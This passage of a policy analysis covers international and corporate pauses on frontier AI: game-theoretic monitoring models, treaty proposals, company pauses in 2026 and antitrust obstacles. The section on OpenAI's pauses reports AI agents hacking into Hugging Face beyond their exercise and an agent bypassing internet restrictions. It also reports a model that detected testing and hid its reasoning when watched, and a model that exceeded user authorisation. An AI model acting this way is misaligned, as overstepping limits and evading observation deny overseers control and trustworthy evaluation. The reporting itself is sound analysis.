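A leader that pauses alone therefore has a year before its rival overtakes it. If both pause, they can stop for longer and use the time for safety research. In Gan's simulations, the risk of catastrophe is 80 percent if both race, 29 percent if the leader alone pauses for a year, and 7 percent if both pause for two years. These figures apply only if the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's programme. If the other country still completes its programme, the risk after a two-year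 mutual pause is 79 percent.

### What monitoring has to achieve

Gan then turns the pause into a game with these payoffs:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

In this model, survival is worth 1 and strategic control is worth 4, which the two countries split equally if both pause or both advance. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country. Advancing while the other country pauses is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, or 3.2.

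This is a Prisoners' Dilemma, so without monitoring both countries advance. With monitoring, inspectors discover a secret advance at an average rate of m findings a month. If they find it within the response window, w months, the other country resumes and both get 1.0. If they miss it, the cheater gets 3.2. The chance that they miss it is e^(−mw), so a country will comply if

2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw))

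which means that m must be at least ln(2.2/1.5)/w, or about 0.383/w.

Gan also assumes that monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m, where m is the number of findings a month. Since a mutual pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, neither country will accept more than 1.5/27 findings a month, or about one every 18 months. That rate is just enough to deter cheating when the window is 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, no amount of monitoring is both sufficient and acceptable.

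At the start of the pause, inspectors have 12 months to catch a breakout, and 0.032 findings a month are enough to deter one. Inspectors would then catch only 32 percent of breakouts in time, but this deters cheating because a country that is caught loses 1.5, while one that escapes gains 0.7. A government that feared for its survival might want a much better chance of catching its rival. Even with the most monitoring either country would accept, a breakout at the start would have a 51 percent chance of success. Cutting that chance to 10 percent would take more than three times as much monitoring.

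### Why the window shrinks

Both countries stop improving their models during the pause but keep accumulating chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only once a year because of diminishing returns. A country that cheats later starts from the same model as one that cheats early, but has more chips to improve it with.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings per month needed to deter it | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
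|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

In this model, a race is worth 1.0, so the two countries can sustain cooperation only until month 18.9. At month 24 inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay them. The visible gap between the countries stays the same, unlike in Powell's account of commitment problems, where the balance of power shifts.

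This affects how negotiators should write inspection rules. A requirement to detect cheating within a year is adequate in the first month of the pause. But if the follower cheats in month 12, inspectors who detect it ten months later have met the requirement, even though the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they detected it.

Halving the cost of monitoring greatly extends how long the two countries can sustain cooperation, to month 31.8. A breakout begun after that cannot succeed before both countries restart as planned at month 36. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement can start. With monitoring costs unchanged, matched safety research, in which both countries verifiably do the same safety work, makes the pause itself safer and extends the limit to month 25.5. The limit falls to month 10.9 if the leader takes two months to respond by restarting its programme,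 or if compute doubles every three months instead of every six.

The closer the rivals are, the sooner the follower can catch up. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, and relies on its own research, catches up in 4.4 months. At the baseline cost of monitoring, no pause between such rivals can start. If the rivals are equal in capability as well as compute, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, so whether a pause is supportable depends on how large a lead would be decisive. A pause is supportable until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes a year's worth of full-speed progress, but is never supportable if six months' worth is enough.

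### How far to trust the dates

Gan acknowledges that the values he gives to survival and control are not based on evidence, so month 18.9 is an illustration. The result that the window shrinks is more robust, because it holds whenever the compute a cheater could use keeps growing.

Cooperation may not happen even where it is supportable. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to advance does better by advancing too. Gan's price of monitoring also leaves out the security cost that Coe and Vaynman describe. Including it would make every date earlier.

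Gan also assumes that a country loses its strategic position once its rival overtakes it. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause passes the halted leader. But if the leader restarts on schedule, it still finishes first, at month 39.6. If only finishing first matters, cheating gains the follower little.

The dates also change when Gan replaces the game's assumed risks with those from his simulations. A race is then so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to a breakout, and the follower knows this. The threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation can be sustained only from then until month 10.4.

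### When fear is enough

States might pause without inspectors if they feared losing control of AI enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a game in which two states each choose once between racing and pausing. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for both. Winning safely is worth 1, and the crucial number is C, the harm from losing control on the same scale, so C = 3 means losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good.

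The game has four possible "worlds". In Preemption, racing is the only stable outcome. In Trust, a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable, so each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because it has little chance otherwise.

The two states are in Trust or Safe Harmony if each prefers to pause when its rival does, which requires

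C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. σ is technological uncertainty, which makes the outcome less predictable. For each state, q is its rival's chance of winning if both choose the same policy. The condition is harder for the laggard to meet, because its rival's chance is higher. This formula and a similar one for a state whose rival races give the following results:

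| | Racing is the only stable outcome | In between | A mutual pause is the only stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, winner takes all (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | C below 1.6 | Trust | C above 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | C below 0.8 | Trust | C above 5.9 |
| More technological uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | C below 0.8 | Trust | C above 2.2 |
| Frontrunner with an 88 percent chance | C below 1.4 | Subversion | C above 3.6 |

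A moratorium can therefore serve a state's own interest, and is more likely to if the winner gains less or nobody is sure how to build superintelligence. But a state that pauses in this game can still win, so pausing resembles slow, careful development more than a complete stop. The states also choose only once, so neither can wait for the other to stop and then race ahead.

Roussel and colleagues think fear is growing. They cite polls, the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. This evidence shows public and official concern, but it cannot show whether any government's C is above or below 1.6.

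In Gan's game, greater fear of catastrophe can help or harm a pause. Suppose each country valued survival at more than 8 instead of 1, with control still worth 4. Each would then prefer a mutual pause even to an unanswered breakout, so inspectors would be unnecessary. At values between 3 and 8, a breakout would still be tempting, but the other country would not respond by racing, because a second racer would raise the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 40 percent. Monitoring would then not deter a breakout, since detecting one would bring no response. In Roussel and colleagues' game, when the two states are equals, answering a rival's race adds only about three percentage points of risk, so states remain willing to do it. Whether moderate fear helps or harms a pause therefore depends partly on how much more dangerous two racers are than one.

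### How a pause should end

The games treat the length of the pause as fixed in advance, but governments would have to negotiate it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke surveys earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. On ending commitments, these agreements mainly explain how a member can leave. New START required three months' notice, the Paris climate agreement requires a year and the Washington Naval Treaty required two years. None lists criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose.

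Criteria for lifting the limits are hard to write because those that best track the danger are hard to verify. Everyone can agree on whether a date has passed, but AI may be no safer by then. A council of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might reject its verdict. Finke also considers lifting the limits after a period without serious AI incidents. However, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident, and a good record with today's models would not prove that stronger ones were safe.

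He recommends that the agreement run for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties have not agreed on those conditions by then, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. His model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed governments to study the ozone layer before they had agreed on binding cuts. With AI, the limits would apply from the start, and only the conditions for lifting them would be settled later. The weakness is that deadlock ends the agreement unless the parties agree to extend it, so a government that wanted to resume could reject every proposal and wait.

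A known expiry date also gives developers a reason to prepare. If they are confident that the parties will not renew the limits, they can spend the last year collecting data, designing training runs and building data centres. The limits would then have to cover these preparations too, which would make them harder to enforce. The date also gives lobbyists a single decision to try to influence. The restart could be abrupt. In Gan's model, after a three-year pause, the leader has 64 times as much compute as when the pause began, and makes 18 months' worth of progress in 3.6 months. Finke would raise the limit in steps, which would slow the restart if the parties kept to them.

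Finke would also let a party leave after "extraordinary events", with four months' notice. He has in mind a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to match the members and starts building a data centre. Developers have built a frontier data centre in as little as four months, so a longer notice period might let the outsider catch up before members could respond. If no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

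The same notice period could be dangerous when a member cheats. If the victim had to wait four months before restarting, Gan's catch-up condition would fail at about month four of the pause instead of month 18.9. The agreement therefore needs a separate, much faster procedure for proven breaches.

### Plan A: an enforced tie

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out Plan A, which the group presents as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), which reported its release in July, the plan aims to delay superintelligence until 2040 to give the world time to prepare. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. They allow progress under joint control until AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, then pause for five years.

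The planners considered a permanent stop, but *A Short Summary of AI 2040* says they expect it would fall apart within years or decades, perhaps restarting the race in worse conditions. It adds that a longer pause gives a secret project more time to succeed. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, cites New START's expiry as a warning. Plan A therefore treats the agreement as temporary and aims to finish the necessary safety work before it breaks down.

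Five years is still much longer than any of Gan's supportable pauses. Even if monitoring cost half as much, a longer pause would last only until about month 36. By month 60, according to his equations, the follower could catch up in about one month. The equations describe a pause at an earlier stage of development, so they are only a rough guide to Plan A.

Plan A relies mainly on controlling chips. The two governments would find existing chips and send all new ones to data centres that each side could audit. Plan A estimates that the governments would locate about 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

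Gan's assumptions about research give a similar figure. If capacity rises with the square root of compute, 1.5 percent of a country's chips supply about 12 percent of its research capacity. If the hidden chip stock never grew, the covert project would need nearly twelve years to match the first year of a full-speed programme. The project advances faster in Gan's model because he assumes its compute keeps growing. Plan A therefore depends heavily on inspectors keeping track of new chips. A government could also expel the inspectors and seize the audited data centres on its territory. Its rival would notice at once and could do the same, but both would then race with far more compute than they had in 2029.

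The tie that gives China a reason to join Plan A may also make the plan harder to keep, unless a breakout needs a very large lead to be decisive. *Introducing Plan A* argues that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would favour it. Both countries would raise the ceiling on capability at the same time and by the same amount. But in Gan's model, a tie removes the lead that gives the leader time to respond.

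### A halt without an end date

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would stop progress sooner. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, because the computing needed to reach a given capability has fallen by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, an unmonitored run just under 10²² FLOP could, in a little over four years, match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today.

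Inspectors would enforce the research restrictions by interviewing researchers, encouraging whistleblowers and checking that approved training runs used only permitted methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

The draft has no fixed end date, so developers would have no deadline to prepare for. Possible conditions for lifting the limits include years of success in alignment, strong controls on misuse and a cautious global AI project. World leaders might add others, such as a remedy for unemployment. These conditions are tied more closely to the danger than a date would be, but governments that disagreed about who should benefit from AI could also disagree about whether the parties had met them.

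Scher and colleagues acknowledge a breakout problem. Their draft leaves existing chips in use, so a country that abandoned the agreement might move quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories could give everyone else a decade or more to react, but it would sacrifice useful applications of AI. Article VI of a related draft treaty from September 2025 partly addresses the problem. It presumes approval for chip sales between members but sets stricter rules for chip-making equipment, in case a country joins, builds its own supply chain and then withdraws.

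### Chips, benefits and side payments

Both proposals try to make the agreement worth joining, but they treat the open rivalry differently.

| | Plan A | Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Relative position | Both countries' limits rise together | The United States gives up its lead |
| Compute | Chips go to data centres that both sides audit | Chips stay in use in monitored facilities |
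| Access to benefits | Stronger models become available worldwide | Members keep today's AI and may gain access to infrastructure |
| Payments or pressure | Other countries share in AI-generated wealth | Members gain security; outsiders face chip controls and possibly sanctions |

Under equal limits on capability, the two countries can still have unequal shares of compute and unequal economies. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes an economy that roughly doubles every year during Plan A's slowdown. *Introducing Plan A* warns that if the American and Chinese economies started at the same size and grew by 150 and 100 percent a year, the American economy could be nine times as large as China's after ten years. The plan would confine AI-driven growth to zones that all parties could monitor. Inspectors could report a widening gap, but the governments would still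 have to agree on what to do about it.

Scher and colleagues' draft allows less new growth from AI, which leaves countries less to fight over but also offers less to those that want to catch up. Access to chips for permitted uses would matter most to countries that could not otherwise obtain them. China would gain more from the end of the American lead than from this access. The United States would have to believe that a safer world was worth giving up its lead.

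Plan A's payments to other countries resemble the shares of sealskins that compensated Canada and Japan for giving up hunting at sea. A payment between the two main rivals might also help. Gan does not model one, but if the leader promised the follower 0.2 on condition that both kept the pause, the follower would have less reason to cheat, and the limit would move from month 18.9 to about month 26. A payment of 0.3 would be too large, because the leader would gain so little from the pause that no level of monitoring it was willing to pay for would deter it from cheating.

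## What AI developers' own pauses show

AI companies paused parts of their work several times in 2026, usually for weeks. Each company decided on its own and had not promised a rival that it would stop, so these pauses are poor evidence of how well an agreement would hold. They are better evidence of how much time a company will give up voluntarily and what it works on in the meantime.

### From an open letter to conditional pledges

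In an open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to pause training for at least six months on any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all the main developers. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the developers could not arrange this quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk.

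No developer paused. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he was describing existing plans. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4, and in July Musk launched an AI company, xAI. Anthropic and Meta also released new models that July. Neither was clearly stronger than GPT-4, so both were within the letter's terms. No government imposed a pause before the six months ran out in September.

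The letter gave developers no procedure for stopping together. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal published later that year, sets one out. A developer would test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, the developer would pause related work and tell the others, who would also pause until they had adequate safeguards. The simplest version relies on public pressure alone. In stronger versions, the developers sign an agreement to pause, accept the verdict of a shared auditor, or are required by law to pause.

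AI companies wrote pledges of their own. In an early one, OpenAI's charter said that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its models became dangerous before it had adequate safeguards.

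Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei puts the usual gap between American developers at a few months, so Anthropic may rarely have a lead large enough to require it to pause.

OpenAI had given itself similar flexibility in 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* lets the company relax its requirements if it confirms that a competitor has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also say publicly that it is doing so, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more careful than the competitor. These conditions make the rule narrower than the summary in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, a podcast transcript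 from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours: "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well."

Both clauses make one company's restraint depend on what the others do, just as the threat to retaliate did for the fishing fleets. But a fleet retaliates to make its rival return to port, while a company that lowers its safeguards only avoids falling behind. Lowering them gives the rival no reason to raise its safeguards again.

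### OpenAI stops after accidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well a large group of its AI agents could hack. The agents went beyond the exercise and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

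OpenAI said in August that it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards successful attempts, for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI kept selling its existing models during this time, and its competitors carried on. Musk's renamed company, SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.6 on 12 August. On 3 September, OpenAI began to release a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra.

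OpenAI released Astra even though the researchers who tested it had told the company that they could not establish whether it was safe. 80,000 Hours reports that about half the time the model detected that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. 80,000 Hours is arguing that companies cannot slow down on their own, and it doesn't mention that OpenAI restricted Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Even with that restriction, OpenAI alone decided when it had paused for long enough.

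A second pause followed within three weeks. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

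OpenAI also shelved a product. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised. GPT-6 Astra remained available, so customers missed only an upgrade.

Google did not wait and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a news repost hostile to Anthropic's proposals. OpenAI later said that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reports. OpenAI has not published an estimate of this burden, and it had a reason to stress it because it was asking for standards that would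 impose the same burden on its rivals.

OpenAI stopped because something had gone wrong. Customers, investors and the authorities were watching, and a second break-in might have hurt the company more than the delay did. These pauses show that a developer will stop when it sees a danger to itself. An agreement between rivals would also have to hold during months without an incident, when the danger is less obvious and falling behind is the more immediate worry.

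During one effort to tighten security, OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and reassigned the engineers to that effort, its president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview covered by Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. That is a large diversion for a company under competitive pressure, but the other three-quarters of the projects continued.

### The statements of September

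On 12 September Amodei published the first of his essays on pacing. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that this commitment lets others check Anthropic's work without slowing it, and that slowing down always depends on somebody else.

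Altman said that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Altman soon explained that "pacing" did not mean stopping. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he said OpenAI now writes a safety case before any large reinforcement-learning run that it expects to make a model significantly more capable. A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. He hoped other laboratories would do the same but did not make OpenAI's practice conditional on it.

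Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. According to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, *The Washington Post* was reporting by early November that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had continued to release advanced models despite their calls to slow down.

The leaders had not promised to stop releasing models, so these releases do not show that they broke a promise. Developers also spend months training and testing a model, so those that came out in September were probably almost finished when Amodei wrote. A slowdown that began that month might not show in products until the following year. To detect one, outsiders would need to know how fast each company was improving before and after September. No company had committed to a specific pace, so no release could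 show that it had gone too fast.

### What the White House Accord binds anyone to

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest thing to a joint text. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. Each company commits to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for the subject. The signatories agreed in December on dates for the auditors and for minimum standards.

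Trump called the accord "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026), but no court can enforce it, and a company that left would owe the others nothing. The accord might still gain some indirect legal force, since American regulators can act against companies that deceive their customers, and investors can sue over false statements. A company that falsely claimed to have an auditor, for example, could face legal trouble for the claim.

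None of its undertakings limits how large a model a company may train, how fast it may improve its models or when it may release them, so a company could fulfil all of them without slowing down. A bad audit at one company would not oblige the other five to do anything, although it would under the shared-auditor version of *Coordinated Pausing*.

The accord still has some use. A later pause would need monitoring, and auditors who already knew each company's systems could start checking a real limit sooner. But the six companies could comply with this agreement for years without showing that they could keep a pause.

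### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's decision to delay pre-training until January had a different cause from OpenAI's pauses. Amodei said that no safety or security incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference, to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

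Press accounts differ on what else Anthropic stopped. Freedom Bunker reports that all new frontier releases are on hold. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards, and separately limited its own use of one model during testing. Sambad English's narrower account fits better with the release of two models three weeks earlier.

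Anthropic will end the delay when it is satisfied with its progress. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Google had released its latest Gemini 4 model twelve days before the announcement, and no other developer had agreed to wait.

It is hard to know how far a six-week postponement sets a company back. The run may finish less than six weeks late, because smaller experiments continue and the company may have more chips by January. Suppose the run would have taken four months from November. If the compute available for it doubles every six months, as Gan assumes in his model, the same run would take about 3.4 months from January, and the finished model would be between three and four weeks late. The continuing experiments might also produce a better design. A limit on large training runs would encourage the same shift of effort into smaller experiments,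 though moving so many people to safety work counteracts it.

Some critics doubt that outsiders can call it a pause. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software developer's blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the new run begin. The post also cites an earlier disclosure of the delay. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock-market listing, Anthropic included among the risks to investors that it had recently put off pre-training a new model "for more than a month". The post concludes that there probably was a delay, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

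No inspector checked the delay, but securities law, though not designed to verify pauses, gave Anthropic a reason to describe it accurately to people who might sue. Securities disclosures would help much less with a secret breakout, because a company that hid a training run from its rivals would be unlikely to announce it to investors.

Anthropic had delayed a model for longer earlier in the year. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Mythos was already finished, so Anthropic could keep using it internally and learning from it. The pre-training delay was shorter but affected an earlier stage, so the two are hard to compare by length.

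### A two-week wait

Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, to try to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. The wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, and safety and security research is exempt. Amodei wants a law that would set the wait at 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it.

The effect of a wait depends on how often new models arrive. If a developer finishes one every 90 days, a 14-day wait keeps the newest model from working on its successors for 16 percent of the time, and a 60-day wait for 67 percent. With a 90-day wait, each model would be ready to help only when its successor was finished. Even then, research would continue, because the previous model could do it. The wait slows a developer only by the difference between what the two models can contribute, which is small if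 they are similar and large if the new one is a breakthrough.

Amodei calls the 14-day rule an experiment. For now, Anthropic decides which of its models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. Some research will be hard to classify, since a method that makes a model easier to supervise may also make it more useful. A researcher who wants to use the new model early also has an incentive to call the project safety work.

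### OpenAI asks for a shared limit

OpenAI published a proposal a few hours after Amodei's. Altman and Brockman want limits on how much smarter than people AI systems can become, and want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve. The company argues for common standards so that progress can continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*).

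To set the thresholds, OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to each of the N words that actually came next, its perplexity is

exp[−(1/N)(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)]

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A better model might have a perplexity of 5. Pre-training is largely an effort to lower perplexity.

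Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* lists the difficulties with OpenAI's proposal. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its own figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. The proposal also leaves open where the first limit should be, who would verify it and what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

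A limit that does not cover reasoning would encourage developers to compete on reasoning. They could keep a model's perplexity just above the permitted minimum and spend their compute on post-training or on longer reasoning by the finished model. This would repeat the cruiser race of the 1920s, when countries capped what was easiest to specify and competed on everything else. OpenAI proposes using other evaluations alongside perplexity, which might reduce the problem, but each added test gives companies something more to dispute.

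The company has promised to publish its models' perplexity over time. If rivals did the same, outsiders would have a rough record of who was slowing down, which they lacked in September. Amodei welcomed this as a step towards a common measure of capability, according to Diario TI.

### What the companies are still fighting over

None of these pauses settles the companies' commercial rivalry, which is above all over customers. Each week that one company holds back, its rivals can release something better and win business, investors and researchers, as 80,000 Hours explains. Many customers can easily switch to another company's model, so a developer that delays even briefly may lose contracts that are hard to win back.

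Investors add to the pressure, because a listed company must explain to shareholders why it is giving up revenue. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, eleven days before it announced the delay, and Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. ABC News reports that OpenAI said in September it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors approved of the delay, but it does suggest they did not expect a six-week delay to do much harm.

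The developers also depend on one another's products. Cursor, a popular program for writing software, offers models from several developers. After SpaceX bought it, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, with 12 November as the proposed date. Around the same time, OpenAI and Musk's company agreed in public that AI development should slow down, even as they competed to sell models to the same programmers. No pacing proposal addresses this kind of access, and a company that feared losing it would have a stronger reason to keep building its own models.

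A company that pauses training loses its lead faster if rivals can distil its published models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one and so acquires some of its abilities cheaply. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants action against unauthorised distillation and the theft of models. Anthropic has also put its most sensitive work on restricted computing clusters and plans to move more research there to protect its methods. In Gan's model, where the follower gets most of its early progress from the leader's discoveries, such measures would let the leader wait longer.

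When the leading developer slows down, its imitators also have less to copy. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a slowdown within the United States would slow Chinese developers too, because the American models they draw on would be less capable. A company that wants to keep its lead may therefore have a selfish reason to delay releasing a strong model, but much less reason to delay training it.

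### Why competitors cannot simply agree

If each company hesitates to slow down alone, they could agree to slow down together, but competition law makes that risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade in the United States. Companies that violate it can be fined up to $100 million, their executives can face up to ten years in prison, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

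In June the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm, raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, replied that antitrust law might prevent it. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing and limits on output, without asking whether they did any good, and judge most others by their effects on competition. A joint pause could be treated either way. It would delay better models for customers, which resembles a limit on output, but developers could describe it as a safety standard.

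An older case gives some idea of the antitrust risk. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. They settled and accepted a ban on such agreements. A joint pause by AI developers would also be an agreement to slow research, though it would delay a dangerous technology rather than a safer one, as the carmakers allegedly did.

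A case about engineers comes closer to the developers' argument. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from bidding against each other on price because it thought cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that an industry cannot justify an agreement not to compete by arguing that competition itself is unsafe. AI companies might make the narrower claim that they object only to particular training runs, but they would take a large legal risk by relying on a court to agree.

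| Step | Legal position in the United States |
|---|---|
| One company delays its own training | Lawful |
| Several delay separately after reading each other's essays | Generally lawful, unless a court infers a secret agreement |
| Several share test methods and reports of accidents | Usually judged by the effects on competition |
| Several agree how fast to improve their models | Serious risk without government approval |
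| Several ask Congress together for a speed limit | Protected as political petitioning |
| Congress sets the limit | Companies may comply without an agreement |

This may partly explain why the record contains many essays but few agreements. A chief executive can safely announce what his own company will do and say he hopes others will follow, but he cannot safely call them to agree on dates. The accord avoids this problem because it does not restrict anything the companies sell.

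The government could reduce the antitrust risk. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, though customers could still sue. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives companies a legal defence if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved as necessary for national defence. Congress could also pass an exemption. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that policymakers already have the tools they need, and Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination they would permit.

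Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a law before it began work such as hiring auditors and writing safety cases. Amodei wants government support because some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging". These positions are compatible, because companies can do the work Altman meant without permission but may need it to set a common limit on the rate of progress. A company that did not want to slow down could use antitrust law as an excuse, so its willingness to take the steps that need no exemption is a fair test of its sincerity.

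An exemption would create its own problems, because rivals that met to discuss safety could also discuss prices or divide up customers. If they agreed only on training, they might compete harder in areas the agreement left out, as price-fixing cartels do when they build surplus capacity.

### Whom a pacing law would protect

Many opponents think the companies are asking for rules to keep competitors out. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, repeated the charge after Amodei's November essay. He argued that only large companies can afford the lawyers such rules require, so they will write the rules and shut out everyone else.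 He added that Amodei had a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could shut it down.

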